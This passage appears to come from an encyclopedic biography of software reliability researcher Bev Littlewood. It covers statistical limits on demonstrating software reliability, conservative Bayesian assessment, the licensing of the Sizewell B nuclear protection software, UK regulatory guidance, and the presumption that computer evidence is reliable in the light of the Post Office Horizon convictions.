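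The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in advance, and Daniels and Tudor allowed that the simple model might suit an interlock with no memory. Their objection is a fair warning about careless testing, but not a reason to abandon statistics where the model's conditions hold. Littlewood was impressed by the airliners' record. In 2015 he inferred from Boeing's accident statistics that critical computer systems on aircraft like the A320 had demonstrated a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour. That evidence took hundreds of millions of hours in service to accumulate, so it is not available when a new type first carries passengers.

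Many people who agreed with the 1993 paper also misread it, citing it for a fixed limit, often a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, below which nobody could make a claim. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having said this. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing, and it changes over time. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible, although any doubt that the test equipment correctly identifies failures then matters more. Littlewood and Strigini said that if they rewrote the paper, they would mainly put more emphasis on confidence.

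The argument continued in February 2025 in the mailing-list thread *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*. Peter Ladkin, a longtime collaborator of Littlewood's, wrote that the 1993 paper clearly showed that statistical evaluation cannot establish safety requirements at levels 2 to 4 (the strictest) of the international standard IEC 61508. Jones (2025) answered that the paper showed only that this would take a lot of work, perhaps more than it was worth. Ladkin (2025) replied that what people write in a paper often differs from the important result, and asked readers to take his word for what that result was.

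Ladkin's version is too broad for systems that act only on demand. For these, level 2 needs about 4,600 failure-free demands, according to the standard's own table, and Littlewood and Strigini say that testing eventually demonstrated a pfd of 10⁻³ at Sizewell B with high confidence. His version is better supported for continuous operation, where even level 2 takes 46 million hours. Jones is right that the paper shows how much testing each claim requires. But a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires half a million years of running, and the paper states that no solution existed.

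### Worst-case beliefs and road tests

Because prior beliefs matter so much, later work at CSR has concentrated on how few of them an assessor needs to state. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Littlewood and others introduced conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁴. Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer after the test.

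For this example, the most pessimistic case puts the 90% exactly at 10⁻⁴ and the other 10% just above the limit the assessor hopes to establish. If that limit is 10⁻³, about 2,700 failure-free demands raise confidence to 99%, compared with 4,600 for someone who starts from ignorance. But if the assessor were 90% confident only that the pfd was below 10⁻³, no amount of testing would raise that confidence in the worst case. The true pfd could lie just above or just below the limit, and failure-free tests would be almost equally likely either way.

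The method can also account for the kind of doubt Daniels and Tudor raised. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao model an assessor who is unsure whether one demand's outcome affects the next. In the extreme case, where every outcome repeats the one before, a program that passes one test passes them all, so 46,000 successes provide no more evidence than one. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

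In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) brought several of these calculations under one general solution. It gives the lowest probability that a program will handle its next m demands, given its past successes and failures and the assessor's partial beliefs. They stress that which beliefs are conservative depends on the claim being assessed. The most pessimistic beliefs for predicting failure-free operation can differ from those for bounding the pfd, so an assessor has to work out the worst case separately for each claim.

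Autonomous vehicles raise the 1993 problem again, in miles instead of hours. With no prior evidence, a developer would need about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that a design has fewer than one per 100 million miles. In a 2019 paper, Kizito Salako and Strigini, with colleagues from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, applied conservative Bayesian inference to road testing. The Centre for Software Reliability lists the paper among the best three of 134 at that year's main conference on software reliability. A strict assessor would also start counting miles again after every software update. In 2020 Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Xingyu Zhao showed how an assessor with evidence that a new version improves on the old one can carry over some of the confidence gained in the old one.

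## Advice to regulators, industry and the courts

Sizewell B was the first British nuclear reactor to use a computer as its main emergency shutdown system. In the early 1990s regulators had to decide how far to trust a program of about 100,000 lines that had never protected a working reactor. Littlewood had joined the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety in 1990, and according to City St George's, University of London, he took part in the discussions and the controversy that followed.

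### The protection system at Sizewell B

The station has two protection systems. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would use computers and guard against all faults, while a secondary system without computers would guard against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). Littlewood and Strigini put the required pfd for the whole protection system at 10⁻⁷.

Many national regulators wanted radioactive releases from a plant to total fewer than about one in a million years, according to Welbourne in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year, so to meet that target the protection would have to fail on fewer than about one demand in ten million.

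Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988 and published a revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1992. HSE uses "tolerable" for a risk that people will live with to gain some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control and continues to reduce it where practicable. HSE names Littlewood among its outside advisers, and his university says he was responsible for the section on what critical computer systems contribute to the risk.

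One of HSE's working rules was that no single sequence of faults should have more than a one in ten million chance per year of causing a serious release. If a fault happens once in 1,000 years and only the software guards against it, the software needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ to satisfy the rule. If its pfd is 10⁻³, it can guard alone only against faults that happen at most once in 10,000 years, and a backup has to help with more frequent ones.

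A minister said in 1990 that HSE's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which licensed reactors, would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, load fuel until the inspectorate had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990). By October 1991 the inspectorate had published its requirements for the software: excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and thorough testing from the prototype onwards (Hansard).

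At its June 1992 meeting, the advisory committee formally raised its continuing concern that such complex software would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system would not provide enough backup, according to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992). It wanted Nuclear Electric to act before loading fuel. The inspectorate had separately asked the company to consider extending the backup as a "prudent" measure. A Nuclear Electric spokesman denied that the backup was inadequate and said the company would meet its legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

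In January 1993 the British Computer Society's task force on safety-critical software sent the inspectorate an open letter with seven recommendations. Wilkie (1993), in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*, reported that the task force thought it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The task force pointed to gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Its acting chairman, Brian Wichmann, said Nuclear Electric had undoubtedly done a good job. Roy White, the company's manager of control and instrumentation at Sizewell, called the letter very positive but said the reactor's safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

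The argument had reached the public by then, and officials answered about 300 pre-printed postcards about it (Hansard, 1993). An MP asked for an independent investigation, and the minister replied that the inspectorate would cover the matter in its own assessment. In March he reported that the inspectorate had found no safety issue in the society's letter that it was not already addressing (Hansard, 1993). Nuclear Electric saw no need for any change.

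Littlewood belonged to both the committee and the society's task force, but neither newspaper report mentions him, and a committee's position doesn't show what each member thought. He gave his own account later, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000). The software originally had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Assessors had evidence from how it was produced, from extensive testing, and from MALPAS, a tool that analyses a program's code without running it. Littlewood thought the MALPAS exercise impressive, the largest of its kind anyone had attempted, but the tool could not analyse some of the more complex code. The tests were intensive but did not represent the demands a real reactor would make, so nobody could calculate a pfd from them.

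The experts combined all this informally. Littlewood reports that they agreed the evidence supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the wider plant and found that 10⁻³ was enough. The inspectorate accepted the system, and the reactor began supplying electricity in 1995.

The critics had been right that the evidence for the software was weaker than the original claim required. White's point also held up, because the plant's safety case survived a tenfold reduction in the reliability required of the software. After licensing, engineers ran the kind of test that had been missing, with 46,000 demands chosen to resemble real ones. That many demands without a failure would have supported the original 10⁻⁴, but Littlewood and Strigini later said the testing supported only 10⁻³.

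### The study group of 1995 to 1998

In March 1995 the advisory committee set up a study group on computers in safety-critical roles, which Littlewood chaired. Its members included a psychologist (Lisanne Bainbridge), a railway engineer, a Belgian nuclear assessor (Pierre-Jacques Courtois), consultants in software and nuclear safety, and the computer scientist Brian Randell from Newcastle. One member worked for Nuclear Electric and was nominated by the Trades Union Congress. The inspectorate supplied an observer and a technical secretary, who had together published the regulator's account of the Sizewell B software in 1991. The group therefore had first-hand knowledge of the Sizewell B case but was hardly independent.

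The committee met 16 times, and three of the meetings were residential. Small parties visited Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration in Seattle, the French nuclear safety authorities in Paris, and two British companies, one in railway signalling and one in avionics. The committee endorsed a first version in November 1996, and the final report appeared as Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*.

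The group supported the use of computers. It said that they could make nuclear plants safer and cheaper, for instance through better monitoring, and that their record in safety-critical work had so far been good. It didn't want readers to take its long discussion of difficulties as general scepticism. It was concerned that companies often found it hard and expensive to show, at the time of licensing, that a system would be dependable enough.

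On that question the group concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that a safety case should not require more. In practice this means designing the plant to depend less on the program, as the engineers at Sizewell B ended up doing on paper. The group thought that using diverse programs might well help, but it advised great caution about treating their failures as independent, and found claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they assumed complete independence.

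In its third main finding, the group judged that following the existing standards did not by itself show that a system was fit for its purpose. Thirteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what reliability they could claim from following it.

The group's more practical recommendations included leaving out unnecessary functions and isolating the most critical parts of a program from the rest. It asked designers to take more care over requirements, because mistakes at that stage usually do the most harm. More than twenty years later, Daniels and Tudor described an example in their account of the 737 MAX. The group also wanted the organisations involved in licensing the Sizewell B software to write down what they had learned while people still remembered it.

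One recommendation anticipates Littlewood's later emphasis on confidence. Two systems may both have an estimated probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, one based on a long realistic test and the other mainly on expert opinion. Littlewood and colleagues wanted the rules for safety cases to take formal account of that difference. These conclusions were the whole group's, though several closely match what Littlewood had already published with Strigini.

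### From "quite modest" to a number

British inspectors now work with a limit given in guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the successor to the old inspectorate. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) says that 10⁻⁴ is the lowest probability of failure on demand (pfd) anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, and cites the 1998 report. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) gave the same limit, citing both that report and HSE's document on tolerable risk.

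In the earlier edition, ONR also interpreted the general standard, IEC 61508, cautiously. The standard's top level covers pfds from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, but ONR normally gave credit only for the worse end of that range, 10⁻⁴, and treated the lower levels in the same way.

ONR's figure conflicts less than it seems to with Littlewood and Strigini's objection to fixed limits, because it applies where a failure could lead to a large release of radioactive material, and the guidance allows for a stronger claim if techniques improve. A common limit is also easier for inspectors to apply consistently. However, a very simple program that has undergone an exceptionally long test may get less credit than the evidence justifies.

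To support any serious claim, the operator must show that the system was produced to a high standard, and people independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product. The inspectorate asked for very similar evidence in 1991. ONR also highly recommends statistical testing.

Where a plant needs better than 10⁻⁴, ONR expects a simple backup without software, as at Sizewell B. The primary system there typically contributed 10⁻³ and the secondary 10⁻⁴, which multiply to 10⁻⁷. ONR regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to justify multiplying their figures this way, and cites work by Littlewood and Povyakalo on the problem. It will consider two computer systems only as a special case.

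Other countries had been more willing to multiply the failure probabilities of two systems together. Welbourne understood that the Canadian station at Darlington had two computer-based shutdown systems, treated as independent, each with a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 10⁻⁴. The French combined two computer-based systems, one with a pfd of about 10⁻⁴ and the other about 10⁻². The Canadian regulator did demand much more evidence late in the project, including about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns. For an assessor with no prior knowledge of the system's reliability, that many successes give only about 63% confidence that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ or better.

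Requirements have since become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini noted with some dismay that the protection system of the UK EPR, the reactor design chosen for Hinkley Point C, needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times lower than Sizewell B's. During its review of the design, ONR required EDF and AREVA to justify revised reliability figures for the protection systems, separately and in combination.

### Industry, panels and television

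In the 1980s Littlewood advised IBM on Cleanroom development, a method that suited his approach unusually well. In Cleanroom, programmers check their work by reasoning about it instead of running it and fixing what goes wrong. A separate team then tests the program on inputs chosen at random to match expected use, so the results can support an estimate of reliability. In 2000 Littlewood cited work on Cleanroom as part of the evidence that companies could do such testing under realistic conditions and that their predictions could then prove accurate in service.

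From 1992 to 1994, Littlewood served on a US National Research Council panel of statisticians and software engineers. The panel published its findings in 1996 as *Statistical Software Engineering*.

He also tried to reach people outside the profession. On 24 October 1990 BBC2 broadcast an edition of its science series *Antenna* on safety-critical software, which Littlewood presented and had written with T. Haines. He appeared in other documentaries and in news programmes on radio and television.

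### Computer evidence in court

In his last years of publishing, Littlewood wrote about the legal presumption in England and Wales that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. City St George's, University of London lists three papers on the subject, from 2020, 2021 and 2022, all in a journal of digital evidence law. His co-authors included the barristers Paul Marshall and Stephen Mason and the computer scientists Peter Ladkin, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas.

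Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. After the repeal, courts applied the ordinary presumption that machines work to computers as well.

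The case for presuming that a computer was working properly is mainly practical. Courts constantly use computer records, from bank statements to telephone logs, and few are disputed. Proving every time that each computer involved had worked would be expensive, and as systems grew more complex, fewer witnesses could honestly vouch for them. The prosecution must still prove that a record is reliable once the defendant produces real evidence of a malfunction.

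But the defendant may have no way of getting such evidence. Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, showed shortfalls at many branches. The people who ran those branches were held responsible, and courts convicted hundreds of them of theft, fraud or false accounting. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's known errors. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in the system could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by an act in 2024.

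*The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (2020), by Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby and Thomas, objects to both versions of the law. Both versions treat a computer as either working properly or not, although a program that is right most of the time may still be wrong about one disputed entry. Littlewood had already rejected this binary view in his reply to Tudor.

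An invented example shows how a very good average can mislead a court. Suppose that 10,000 branches each process 1,000 transactions a day, and that the software gets one transaction in ten million wrong. Almost any user would call that reliable, but it produces one false entry a day on average, or 365 a year. Prosecutors look at the branches with unexplained shortfalls, not a random sample, and those are where the false entries will be. If dishonest staff cause another 365 shortfalls a year, the software causes half of all the shortfalls.

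After a justice minister invited Marshall to suggest improvements, he, Littlewood and others wrote *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). It proposed that anyone relying on a computer record should routinely disclose the system's known errors and how its owners manage and change it. If that material was missing or raised doubts, they would have to justify relying on the record. This answers much of the practical objection, since a well-run organisation should already have such documents, but disclosure would still add work in cases where nobody has reason to doubt the computer.

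The title of the 2022 paper, a briefing note, criticises the presumption for its "unforeseen and unjust consequences". In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software. Any new rule has to specify which evidence it covers. A text message that a phone has only stored raises few of the doubts that a balance calculated by an accounting system does, but many ordinary records fall between the two.
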